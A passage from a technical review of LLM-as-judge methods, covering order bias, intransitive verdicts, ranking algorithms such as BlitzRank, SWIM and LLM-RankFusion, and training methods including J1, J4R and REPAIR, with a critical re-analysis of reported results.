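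Those results used two calls per pair. With a single call in random order, the tournament method reached 68.0 after 250 calls, whereas with two calls per pair it levelled off at 67.0 after 450. The two-call rule was crude, however, so this doesn't show that order averaging is wasteful. The rule declared the first passage the winner only if it won in both orders. About a fifth of pairs gave conflicting verdicts, and for those the rule gave the win to whichever passage the program listed second. Averaging soft verdicts might have made better use of the second call.

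The tournament method's advantage also depended on the data. Across seven datasets, it averaged 56.8 with 232 calls per query. Bubblesort, which swaps neighbouring passages when the judge prefers the lower one, averaged 60.4 with 941 calls when it stopped after finding the top ten. Most of bubblesort's lead came from two datasets on which BM25 was already strong, probably because bubblesort tends to leave passages where they started.

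*BlitzRank* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) extends the idea of skipping implied comparisons. The judge orders ten or twenty passages at a time, and the program records the resulting preferences and all those that follow by transitivity. It stops once the relation between each of the current top ten and every other passage is known. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash as judges, the version with groups of ten averaged 56.9 on 14 datasets and used about 42,000 tokens per query, compared with 57.0 and 324,000 for sorting by pairwise comparisons. Much of the reduction presumably comes from showing ten passages at once, since a pairwise judge has to read the same passage many times.

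When BlitzRank finds a cycle, it reports the passages involved as tied. In the running example, this would put A, B and C in one tier and D below them, which represents the judge's preferences more accurately than an arbitrary order. BlitzRank doesn't search for cycles, but it can find one when the judge ranks three or more passages at once, because the new list can contradict a preference already recorded or inferred. If the judge compared only two passages at a time, BlitzRank would never find a cycle, because it would request comparisons only for pairs whose order was still undetermined.

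On one dataset, GPT-4.1's verdicts split 100 passages into an average of 93.7 tiers with groups of ten and 85.3 with groups of twenty. Passages in the same tier had similar BM25 scores, which suggests that the ties mostly reflected real similarity. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong verdict could merge a long chain of passages into one tier, but they saw little sign of this with capable models.

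### LLM-RankFusion: merging several sorts

If the result of a sort depends on where it starts, one remedy is to run several sorts and merge their rankings. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps. First, it averages the log-odds over both orders of each pair, with an example in the prompt showing that the order shouldn't matter. It then produces several rankings using different sorting algorithms, prompts or judges. Finally, it merges them with a method such as the Borda count, which here adds up each passage's positions.

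They first showed how much the starting order can matter when conflicting verdicts count as ties. With Llama-3-8B as judge, bubblesort scored 65.4 when it started from the BM25 order and 41.5 when it started from the reverse. With a 2023 version of GPT-4, the scores were 72.0 and 67.7. Heapsort was much less sensitive, losing 2.6 points with Llama-3-8B and 0.5 with GPT-4.

Zeng and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to violations of transitivity, but strict cycles were rare. Llama-3-8B produced about 29 in about 161,700 triples, compared with about 6,200 violations when ties count. Ties are the more likely cause. Bubblesort doesn't swap tied passages, so a relevant passage that starts near the bottom can stay there. In a separate test, apparently with averaged log-odds and the example in the prompt, bubblesort with Llama-3-8B scored 68.7 starting from the reversed list, only 2.8 points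 less than starting from the BM25 order. So most of the sensitivity was gone before any rankings were merged.

Merging helped when the rankings came from one judge with ten different prompts. The individual heapsort rankings averaged 70.1, and merging them with the Borda count raised the score to 71.8. But ten heapsorts of 100 passages take about 9,700 comparisons, almost twice as many as a full round robin, so merging loses the main advantage of sorting. Zeng and colleagues don't report how the merged ranking compares with one based on every pair, which would be a fair test.

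Merging six judges gave smaller gains. On two datasets, the merged ranking beat the best single judge by 0.1 to 0.8 points. On four others, Qwen2.5-32B alone beat the Borda ranking in seven of eight comparisons. Zeng and colleagues argue that merging is still useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best.

The evidence that merging makes rankings more stable is mixed. Across ten random starting orders, the Borda ranking varied less than any single judge's ranking with heapsort, but with bubblesort it varied more than five of the six judges' rankings. Merging different ranking methods also failed to protect against a bad starting order. With Llama-3-8B and the reversed list, the merged ranking scored 56.1, lower than four of the five rankings it combined.

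### Swiss-style tournaments

Xu and colleagues combine the savings of sorting with a fitted ranking. Their method, called SWIM, borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players face opponents with similar results. To add a new model to a leaderboard of M models, SWIM

1. matches it against a randomly chosen model on every instruction in the benchmark,
2. fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results so far,
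3. matches it against the model with the closest score that it hasn't yet faced, and
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has played about log₂ M matches.

Placing a model among 16 others takes four matches instead of 16. Building a leaderboard of 20 models from scratch takes 65 matches, about a third as many as a round robin.

A contradictory result harms the ranking less here than in merge sort. Each match averages verdicts over many instructions, so it is much less noisy than a single comparison. The Bradley-Terry model also re-estimates every score after each match, so later results can correct an early mistake, whereas merge sort never revisits a placement.

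When Xu and colleagues drew random groups from their 20 models, SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round robin's did, and better than those from AlpacaEval's fixed baseline. The test didn't include length control. It was also an easy test of robustness to cycles, because the judge's overall win rates contained no cycles.

Matching models with similar scores gives the most information about the order of neighbours, but too many close matches can leave distant parts of a leaderboard poorly connected. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) examines this problem using human votes on 30 models. It compares two designs with 1,650 comparisons each, one that kept repeating comparisons within groups of three models and one that linked models across the whole set. The results fit the paper's theory that score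 accuracy depends more on which models are compared than on how many comparisons each one receives. SWIM's random first opponent provides some links between distant models, but a larger leaderboard might need more than one per model.

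## Does training on swapped pairs make a judge consistent?

Averaging, rank aggregation and sorting all leave the judge unchanged. Anyone who can retrain the judge could also try to make its contradictions rarer. A judge that gave the same verdict in either order would also need only one query per pair.

### Showing the judge both orders

The simplest method is swap augmentation. If a training example shows answer x before answer y and labels the first answer as better, augmentation adds a copy that shows y first and labels the second answer as better. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to JudgeLM, an earlier family of fine-tuned judges.

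Doubling the data makes training slower, so some developers keep one copy of each pair and make sure that the better answer comes first half the time. Others swap the answers on each pass through the data. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, list this as a routine setting. (The "position" in their title is a place in the judge's reply, not the order of the answers.)

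All these methods stop the judge from learning that one position wins more often, but they don't directly teach it to give the same verdict on both orderings of a pair. As Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *J4R*, the model processes the two copies as separate examples. Suppose the judge can't tell whether x or y is better. If it picks the first answer both times, it is right on one copy and wrong on the other. If it picks x both times, it is right on both copies or on neither. Either way it scores one half on average, so training doesn't favour the consistent judge over the biased one.

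### J1: a reward only if both verdicts are correct

Two methods from May 2025, J1 and J4R, link the copies through reinforcement learning. The judge writes a group of replies to the same prompt, each with some reasoning and a verdict. A program rewards each reply, usually with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

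In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges in this way on 22,000 pairs of answers to chat and mathematics questions. They needed no human labels because they deliberately made one answer in each pair worse. For chat questions, for example, a model produced the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the question. They put both orders of a pair in the same batch, the set of examples that the model processes before each update, so they could reward the judge only if it was correct in both orders.

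The new reward changes what pays when the judge can't tell which answer is better:

| What the judge does | Average reward per verdict | Average reward if both must be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Picks the same answer in both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint reward therefore favours consistent guessing, even when the judge has learned nothing about the answers. A reward for matching verdicts alone would be worse, because a judge could earn the full reward by always preferring the longer answer, no matter how often that answer was wrong.

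The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter judge. PPE Correctness is a set of 12,700 answer pairs with checkable solutions, and JudgeBench here has 350 pairs. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy across the two answer orders.

| Training | PPE: average accuracy | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: verdict changes | JudgeBench: average accuracy | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: verdict changes |
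|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.9 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| One random order per pair | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 53.9 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both orders, ordinary reward | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 57.3 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Both orders, joint reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

Adding swapped copies to the training data did not affect how often verdicts changed on PPE. On JudgeBench, it reduced the changes by about five points, or 18 pairs. Training the model to judge reduced the changes on PPE by more than seven points, even with only one order per pair.

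The joint reward made the judge more consistent on PPE, where verdict changes fell from 36.8 to 28.7%, but average accuracy fell slightly, from 58.8 to 58.3%. The accuracies imply that the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders rose from 21.5 to 27.3%, while the share it got right in both orders rose from 39.1 to 43.9%. So when the judge stopped contradicting itself, it settled on the wrong answer at least as often as on the right one. We would expect this from a reward that favors consistent guessing.

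It also fits Shaik and colleagues' finding that judges do no better than chance on pairs where swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. If a judge can't tell two answers apart, training it to choose consistently won't give it the information it needs to pick the better one.

EvalPlanner, an earlier judge of the same size trained on the same pairs with a different algorithm, is a clearer example of a judge that is consistent but not accurate. It changed its verdict on only 25.7% of PPE pairs, less often than any J1 version in the table, but its average accuracy was 52.7%, close to chance.

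The main J1 models were trained on both orders of each pair with the ordinary reward. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, still changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE pairs and 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the order was swapped.

### J4R: comparing verdicts across both orders

J4R links the two orders through the advantage instead of the reward. For each pair, the judge writes 32 replies, 16 in each order. A reply with reward R then has the advantage

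(R − mean of all 32) / (standard deviation of all 32) + (R − mean of its own order) / (standard deviation of its own order).

The first part is the joint term and the second is the own-order term. J4R also adds or subtracts 0.5 depending on the reply's format. The following example omits this adjustment.

Suppose the judge favours the first answer. It is right in 12 of 16 replies when the better answer comes first, but only 4 of 16 when it comes second. The mean reward is 0.75 and 0.25 in the two orders, respectively, and 0.5 overall. The standard deviation is 0.43 within each order and 0.5 overall.

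| Verdict | Joint term | Own-order term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, better answer first | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, better answer first | −1.00 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Right, better answer second | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Wrong, better answer second | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

The judge rarely chooses the second answer in either order. When it does, training adjusts it most strongly, encouraging the choice if it is correct and discouraging it if it is wrong.

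The joint term matters most when the judge's verdict depends entirely on position. If the judge always picks the first answer, all 16 replies in one order are right and all 16 in the other are wrong. Replies in the same order then all have the same reward, so the own-order terms are zero, and the judge learns nothing from the pair under ordinary GRPO on duplicated data. The joint term is still +1 for the right verdicts and −1 for the wrong ones.

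J4R rewards each reply for being correct, and the other order only changes what that reply is compared with. Unlike J1's joint reward, J4R's reward includes no bonus for a matching pair of verdicts.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics and reading questions. They compared several methods on JudgeBench and on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 difficult pairs. They count a judge as correct on a pair only if it is right in both orders. The table also gives the average accuracy over the two orders, calculated from their figures on the assumption that every reply contained a valid verdict.

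| Training | JudgeBench: swap consistency | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: average accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench: swap consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 49.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 37.7 | 53.4 |
| Balanced orders | 73.4 | 52.0 | 65.3 | 75.5 | 41.3 | 53.6 |
| Duplicated pairs, same training time | 76.0 | 51.1 | 63.1 | 71.6 | 38.8 | 53.0 |
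| Duplicated pairs, double training time | 77.7 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Joint term alone | 69.4 | 49.1 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 38.0 | 53.7 |
| Both terms (J4R) | 81.1 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 80.5 | 45.0 | 54.8 |

J4R had the highest swap consistency on both benchmarks, 12 points above the starting model. It did better than duplication even when duplication took twice as long to train. Duplication, which is plain swap augmentation, also raised consistency. With equal training time, it did better than balanced orders on one benchmark and worse on the other.

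The share of pairs that J4R judged correctly in both orders rose by more than seven points on each benchmark, but average accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 1.4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the same verdict in both orders. On balance, about 63% of the JudgeBench pairs on which the judge stopped changing its verdict became right in both orders, but 37% became wrong in both. That split is better than the one J1's joint reward produced on PPE.

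Even the small rise in average accuracy can't be attributed to consistency, because the training also rewarded correct verdicts. Separating the two effects would require a judge trained to be equally accurate without the link between orders. The duplicated version is the closest to such a judge, and its average accuracy fell slightly while its consistency rose.

Training with the joint term alone barely changed the judge. Xu, Zhou and colleagues explain that when the judge does much better in one order than the other, training reinforces right verdicts in the weaker order too little, because it compares them with the stronger order. This explanation seems incomplete, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the joint term still reinforces every right verdict and discourages every wrong one, so the judge should have learned something. There may also have been a problem with that training run.

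Differences of a few points between runs are hard to interpret. When the researchers varied the number of replies per pair, J4R's consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench was 74.9% with 16 replies, 72.5% with 24, 80.5% with 32 and 80.0% with 64. This uneven pattern suggests that chance plays a sizeable part. J4R with 16 replies did no better than balanced orders with 32, although it needed fewer.

Training on reasoning tasks made the judge worse at some other tasks. Its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions, though it rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. A version that started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with weaker judging skills, improved on all three.

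Larger models could be as consistent without such training. On ReasoningJudgeBench, GPT-4.1 and o1, two general-purpose OpenAI models that the researchers only prompted, reached 81.7% and 87.5%. The strongest judges of 2026 rarely change their verdicts when the answers are swapped, so this training is probably most useful for small models used to save money.

### Order sensitivity in judges trained in 2026

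Randomising the order of the answers has become a normal part of training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, built from two copies of Qwen3-8B. One copy writes a list of criteria for the question, and the other, the judge, uses the list to compare two answers. The researchers shuffle the answers while they train the judge.

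They measured its accuracy on six benchmarks with the answers in the original order and again with every pair swapped. The two accuracies differed by 1.2 points on average. The gap was 2.4 points for Rubric-RM, an earlier system of the same type trained without reinforcement learning. It was 4.2 and 5.7 points for two versions of RM-R1-7B, and about 22 points for RRM-7B. On one set of instruction-following questions, RRM-7B's accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other.

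A judge can have a small accuracy gap between the two orders and still change many of its verdicts, because errors in the two orders can cancel. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders, even though its verdict changes on every pair when the answers are swapped. When J1's 8B judge was trained on both orders with the ordinary reward, its accuracies on PPE differed by only 0.8 points, but its verdict changed on 36.8% of pairs.

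Xu, Liu and colleagues credit the shuffling for Rubric-ARM's small gap, but they don't compare it with a version trained without shuffling, only with judges that also differ in other ways. They also don't rely on shuffling alone. When they use Rubric-ARM to train other models, they query it in both orders and either discard pairs with conflicting verdicts or average the two results.

*ConsistRM* (2026) reports a more direct measure. It uses self-training, in which a model learns from labels it helped to produce, and takes consistency into account when creating those labels. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, this raised a swap consistency score by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for a more ordinary form of fine-tuning. The paper suggests that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model shallow links between prompts and verdicts on difficult examples. That may be right, but a higher consistency score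 could also mean that the model more often gives the same wrong verdict in both orders, as was partly the case for J1.

### Scoring each answer separately

A pointwise judge avoids the problem because it scores one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap. If each answer keeps a fixed score, the verdicts also can't form a cycle, and ties are consistent. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C.

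This guarantee depends on storing the scores. A judge that varies between calls might give answer A a score of 7.2 in one comparison and 6.8 in the next, so scoring the answers again for every comparison could bring cycles back.

Human graders rarely provide scores, but Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise judge using only pairs of answers. The judge scores each answer in a pair separately from 0 to 10, and receives a reward if the better answer gets the higher score.

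The paper concludes that pointwise judges outperform pairwise ones on accuracy in both orders. On PPE, for example, the 8B pointwise judge picked the better answer in 53.8% of pairs and tied in 9.4%, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders in only 39.1%. But this comparison gives the pairwise judge no credit for pairs it gets right in only one order, so random guessing would score just 25%. The table also shows a fairer count, which gives half a point for ties and for pairs the judge got right in only one order.

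| Test | Pairwise, strict | Pointwise, strict | Pairwise, half points | Pointwise, half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, 8B judge | 39.1 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| PPE, 70B judge | 61.2 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| JudgeBench, 8B judge | 42.0 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| JudgeBench, 70B judge | 60.0 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 |

With half points, the pointwise judge is ahead in only one of the four tests. It is more coherent, but not clearly better at telling good answers from bad ones.

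Scoring answers separately makes close answers harder to tell apart. The 70B pointwise judge gave both answers the same score on 13.7% of PPE pairs. When Whitehouse and colleagues compared the smaller pointwise judge with a pairwise judge that also gave scores, the pointwise judge's scores for better and worse answers were closer together. Xu, Zhou and colleagues argue that a second answer gives the judge something to measure against, and cite evidence that people also find comparing easier than scoring. A comparison can also reveal errors. If two solutions to a mathematics problem reach different results, at least one must be wrong, but a judge that sees only one solution might miss the error.

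Averaging several scores for the same answer breaks most ties. On a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, the 70B pointwise judge agreed with the voters on 50.6% of pairs when it scored each answer once and on 65.1% when it averaged 32 scores. The pairwise judge reached 66.3% with a single verdict per pair.

With these extra scores, pointwise judging can take more calls than pairwise judging. Scoring 16 answers once each takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240. Scoring each answer 32 times takes 512. Pointwise judging takes fewer calls again when there are more than 33 answers, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers.

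Pairs can still help to train a judge that will only score single answers. Zangooei and colleagues trained small judges to check an answer against a criterion, such as whether it contains a hallucination. For each labelled answer, a model writes a counterfactual, a similar answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. Another model checks the pair in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if both verdicts match the intended labels. The judge trains on the single answers and on the pairs in both orders, but in use it scores only one answer at a time.

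Across six criteria, this raised the average macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally, from 87.9 to 90.4. Training on the pairs alone reached only 75.9. The gain may come partly from the counterfactual answers, since the judge trained only on single answers never saw them. These judges can't produce a full ranking, because a pass-or-fail verdict only sorts answers into two groups.

*FairJudge* (2026) combines scoring answers separately with comparing them in pairs. It uses GRPO to reward verdicts that stay stable across evaluation settings. Zangooei and colleagues describe it as training the judge's scores and comparisons to agree on the same examples. This is a stricter requirement than swap consistency, because if every comparison matched a fixed score for each answer, the verdicts would also be transitive. J1 and J4R never compare verdicts on different pairs.

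## Does training on pairs implied by a ranking make a judge coherent?

A training set built from rankings can cover both swap consistency and transitivity. If all the labels for a question fit one ranking, they contain no cycles, and whenever A beats B and B beats C, the judge is also trained on A beating C.

REPAIR builds such a set from labels that contradict each other. Liu, Guo and colleagues described the method in *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of *Aligning with Logic* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). They noted that people who compare texts typically agree on only 60 to 80% of pairs, and they suspected that a judge trained on the resulting contradictions learns to contradict itself.

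### How REPAIR works

REPAIR treats each source text and its candidate answers separately:

1. It calculates each answer's win-loss rate (wins minus losses, divided by comparisons) from the existing labels.
2. It ranks the answers by this rate.
3. It writes out a comparison for every pair that the ranking puts in order, whether or not anyone compared the two. Comparisons that nobody made are implied pairs. Original labels that contradict the ranking drop out, and so do pairs with equal rates.
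4. It includes each pair in both presentation orders.
5. Optionally, it adds a negated copy of each example, which asks which answer is worse and has the opposite label.

The judge then learns from these examples by ordinary fine-tuning.

Suppose the true order of four summaries is P, Q, R, S. People have compared all six pairs, and exactly one label is wrong. The table shows three possible cases.

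| Wrong label | Win-loss rates | Effect of REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Q over P | Q 1, P 1/3, R −1/3, S −1 | Keeps the wrong label |
| R over P | P, Q and R 1/3, S −1 | Drops the wrong label and two correct ones |
| S over P | P and Q 1/3, R and S −1/3 | Corrects the wrong label but drops two correct ones |

The same pattern holds for larger sets in which every pair has one label. A single wrong label moves the better answer down one place and the worse answer up one. Neighbours trade places, answers two places apart end up tied, and only answers at least three places apart stay in the right order. Three of the six pairs in the example are neighbours, so REPAIR would leave half of single errors untouched. No method that looks for contradictions could find those errors, because the labels still fit a ranking.

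### How one error can become several

Sparse labels create a different risk, because one wrong label can produce several wrong training pairs. Suppose a fifth summary, T, is worse than the other four, but its only label wrongly prefers it to S. If the other six labels are correct, T's single win gives it a win-loss rate of 1, which ties it with P for first place. REPAIR then produces nine pairs, three of which are wrong: T over Q, T over R and T over S. With both orders and negated copies, the judge trains on 36 examples, 12 of them wrong, and no example contradicts another.

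Even correct labels can produce wrong implied pairs. If the true order from best to worst is P, Q, R, S, and people compare P, R and S with each other but compare Q only with P, then Q loses its only comparison and has a rate of −1. R beats S and loses to P, so its rate is 0. REPAIR therefore creates the pair R over Q, although Q is better.

### The main experiment

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on *Summarize from Feedback*, a set of human comparisons between summaries. The labels were already coherent, with a transitivity score of 98.4 for sets of five summaries, so the researchers flipped a random 10%, which lowered the score to 87.6. They trained one judge on the resulting labels, one on the data that REPAIR built from those labels, and one on the same REPAIR data with negated copies added. They tested the three judges and the untrained model on 200 instances, each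 a source text with several summaries.

| Training data | Examples | Human agreement | Transitivity (5) | Swap consistency | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Flipped labels | 14,800 | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 30,900 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| REPAIR with negated copies | 61,800 | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the gain in coherence came from training of any kind. Training on the flipped labels alone raised transitivity by 10.8 points and swap consistency by 18.2. REPAIR added another 3.5 and 2.8 points, and agreement with humans stayed about the same.

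The judge trained on flipped labels scored 91.9 for transitivity, compared with 87.6 for its training data. The judge trained on REPAIR's perfectly coherent data still produced cycles in 4.6% of sets. A judge's coherence can therefore differ from that of its labels. The judge learns some general standard for a good summary, which makes its verdicts more consistent than contradictory labels but isn't precise enough to prevent new contradictions.

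Negation invariance, however, fell slightly from 63.8 to about 61 when the judge was trained only on "which is better" questions. Adding the negated copies, which ask "which is worse", raised it to 87.9. The other three scores then fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distraction and forgetting, although differences this small could easily be chance.

### Better labels or just both orders?

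Judging by the size of the repaired dataset, implied pairs played a smaller part than the method's description suggests. Showing each of the 14,800 original pairs in both orders would give 29,600 examples, and REPAIR produced 30,900. The number of distinct pairs therefore grew by only about 4%, from 6.3 to 6.6 per source text. REPAIR also drops tied pairs, so it may have added more implied pairs than this net increase shows, but almost all of the dataset's growth comes from swapped copies.

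Unlike the judge trained on flipped labels, the judge trained on REPAIR's data thus saw each pair in both orders and with corrected labels. It also trained on twice as many examples. Swapped copies alone can make a judge more consistent, as the J4R experiments showed on two benchmarks. Without a judge trained on the flipped labels in both orders for comparison, the gain in swap consistency is weak evidence that ranking helped.

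Liu and colleagues controlled for the amount of data in a further set of runs by drawing a random sample of REPAIR's examples equal in size to the flipped data. They also tried Elo ratings and the Bradley-Terry model in place of the win-loss rate.

| Training data | Human agreement | Transitivity (5) | Swap consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Flipped labels | 71.3 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
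| REPAIR, win-loss rate | 70.5 | 97.5 | 89.4 |
| REPAIR, Elo | 71.4 | 97.7 | 89.7 |
| REPAIR, Bradley-Terry | 71.2 | 98.6 | 91.0 |
| REPAIR, same size as flipped data | 69.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 |
| REPAIR with negated copies, same size | 68.8 | 96.2 | 86.2 |

With equal amounts of data, REPAIR still raised transitivity by 3.9 points and swap consistency by 9.3, but human agreement fell from 71.3 to 69.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to information lost in sampling. This is plausible because a random half of the examples often includes both orders of one pair and neither order of another. By simple calculation, the sample would contain about 11,300 distinct pairs, roughly a quarter fewer than the flipped data. When the number of training examples is fixed, each swapped copy takes the place of a new comparison.

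Coherence, like human agreement, depended little on the ranking method. The win-loss rate scored lowest on all three measures, but the largest difference was 1.6 points, in swap consistency.

### How much of this could be chance?

The sampling error depends on the number of labelled pairs per test instance. If the test instances average 6.3 pairs, as the training instances do, the 200 test instances contain about 1,260 pairs. An agreement rate of 70% then has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two judges' agreement rates has a standard error of 1.8 points if their mistakes are unrelated, and 1.1 points if they give different verdicts on 15% of the pairs.

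By this estimate, the 2.2-point fall in the size-matched run is between 1.2 and 2 standard errors, so it may be noise. The 0.2-point fall in the main experiment is consistent with no change, but also with a two-point loss. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that REPAIR preserves human agreement is reasonable only if a two-point loss would be acceptable.

These standard errors are probably too small, because pairs from the same instance share a source text and often a summary. If each instance counted as one independent observation, the standard error would be 3.2 points for a single judge and up to 4.6 for a difference.

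Both tables report the same untrained model and the same flipped-label condition, so comparing them provides another check. The untrained model's transitivity was 81.1 in one table and 84.7 in the other, a gap as large as REPAIR's gain in the main experiment. Part of this variation should cancel out when comparing judges within a table, if they were all tested on the same instances.

The gap in the flipped-label condition is more worrying. Swap consistency there was 88.4 in the main experiment and 79.6 in the later runs. This 8.8-point difference is about six standard errors under the assumption above, and still more than two if each instance counts once. The choice of test pairs is therefore unlikely to explain it, especially since the untrained model's swap consistency differed by only 2.0 points. More likely, the two training runs produced quite different judges, perhaps because they used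 different random seeds or flipped different labels. REPAIR improves swap consistency by 2.8 points over one of these judges and by 9.8 over the other.

The evidence for a gain in transitivity is stronger. All seven judges trained on REPAIR's summary data scored between 95.2 and 98.6, while the two trained on flipped labels scored 91.9 and 92.4. The two groups overlapped in their agreement with humans, which ranged from 68.8 to 71.4% with REPAIR and was 70.3 and 71.3% with flipped labels.

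### Why random flips are an easy test

It may seem surprising that correcting labels didn't bring the judge closer to people. One reason is that random flips do little lasting damage. If people prefer summary x to summary y with probability p, then after 10% of labels have flipped, the data prefer x with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This is above one half exactly when p is. A preference of 0.70 becomes 0.66, but x is still ahead. With enough data, a judge learns the same winners from the flipped labels as from the original ones, though it should become less confident. None of the experiments includes a judge trained on the original labels, so it isn't clear how much harm the flips did.

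Random flips also suit REPAIR because they affect distant pairs as often as close ones. As the four-summary example shows, distant pairs are where a ranking can correct a mistake. People are more likely to make mistakes or disagree on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label often causes no contradiction at all. The original labels fit this picture. They were 98.4% transitive even though human raters often disagree, so REPAIR would have had few visible contradictions to repair. (Sparse labels also hide contradictions, since a cycle can appear only when people have compared every pair along it.)

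Random flips describe label noise even less well when the labels come from an LLM judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests the assumption that a model's choices come from a single set of scores plus random noise. If so, whenever A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, the probability that A beats C must be at least the larger of those two probabilities. The paper rejects the assumption for nearly every combination of model and dataset.

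Cycles also concentrate on particular texts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* compared eight summaries for each of 30 documents, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. On the worst document, 30.4% of Mistral Small's triples were cyclic, slightly more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The paper concludes that this isn't random noise, but the clustering alone rules out only a uniform error rate. A judge that errs at random on close pairs would also produce most of its cycles on documents whose summaries are about equally good.

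For such a document, a ranking estimated from the judge's verdicts would be mostly arbitrary. REPAIR would turn it into coherent training examples anyway, except where win-loss rates tied.

### Does the trained judge need less repair at inference?

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, with 800 queries for training and 200 for testing. Each query had ten passages, which GPT-3.5-Turbo had ranked by relevance. The team used the trained judges in PairS, the merge-sort method, with and without order averaging, and measured how well the resulting rankings correlated with the reference rankings.

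| Training data | Agreement with labels | Transitivity (5) | Swap consistency | PairS, one order | PairS, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 74.2 | 68.5 | 18.7 | 22.1 |
| Flipped labels | 74.7 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 58.1 | 60.3 |
| REPAIR | 75.0 | 91.3 | 85.9 | 61.0 | 62.6 |

REPAIR raised the PairS score from 58.1 to 61.0. With one query per pair, its judge ranked the passages slightly better than the flipped-label judge did with two, so in this test training could replace the second query. Order averaging still improved the REPAIR judge's score by 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the flipped-label judge.

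Ranking quality improved even though the judge's agreement with the labels on individual pairs hardly changed, probably because the remaining mistakes fell on different pairs. Merge sort produces the worst rankings when the judge reverses two passages that are far apart in the ranking, and such reversals also tend to create cycles. A judge that makes the same number of mistakes, but mostly between neighbours in the ranking, would be more transitive and produce better rankings.

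The table warrants caution because its reference labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a pre-2024 LLM, so it measures agreement with another model, not with people. The labels were also perfectly coherent before the researchers flipped some of them, because the model had ranked the passages. This is an ideal case for REPAIR, which assumes a single correct ranking exists. The PairS scores are averages over 100 runs, which reduces the effect of the starting order but not of the choice of queries. As before, swapped copies alone might explain the smaller benefit from order averaging.

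Negated copies again improved only negation, raising it from 63.1 to 85.5. Transitivity fell by 1.1 points and swap consistency rose by 0.3.

Untrained judges also tend to gain less from the second query when their swap consistency is higher. Liu and colleagues ran PairS with five models on SummEval. Order averaging added 1.2 points for Llama-3-8B, which had the highest swap consistency (76.1), and 3.5 points for Mistral-7B, whose swap consistency was 59.9. Phi-3-mini gained the most, at 4.1 points, but the paper reports its swap consistency as 46.9 in one table and 66.9 in another. The pattern holds across all five models only if the lower figure is correct.

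### Deleting contradictions instead of correcting them

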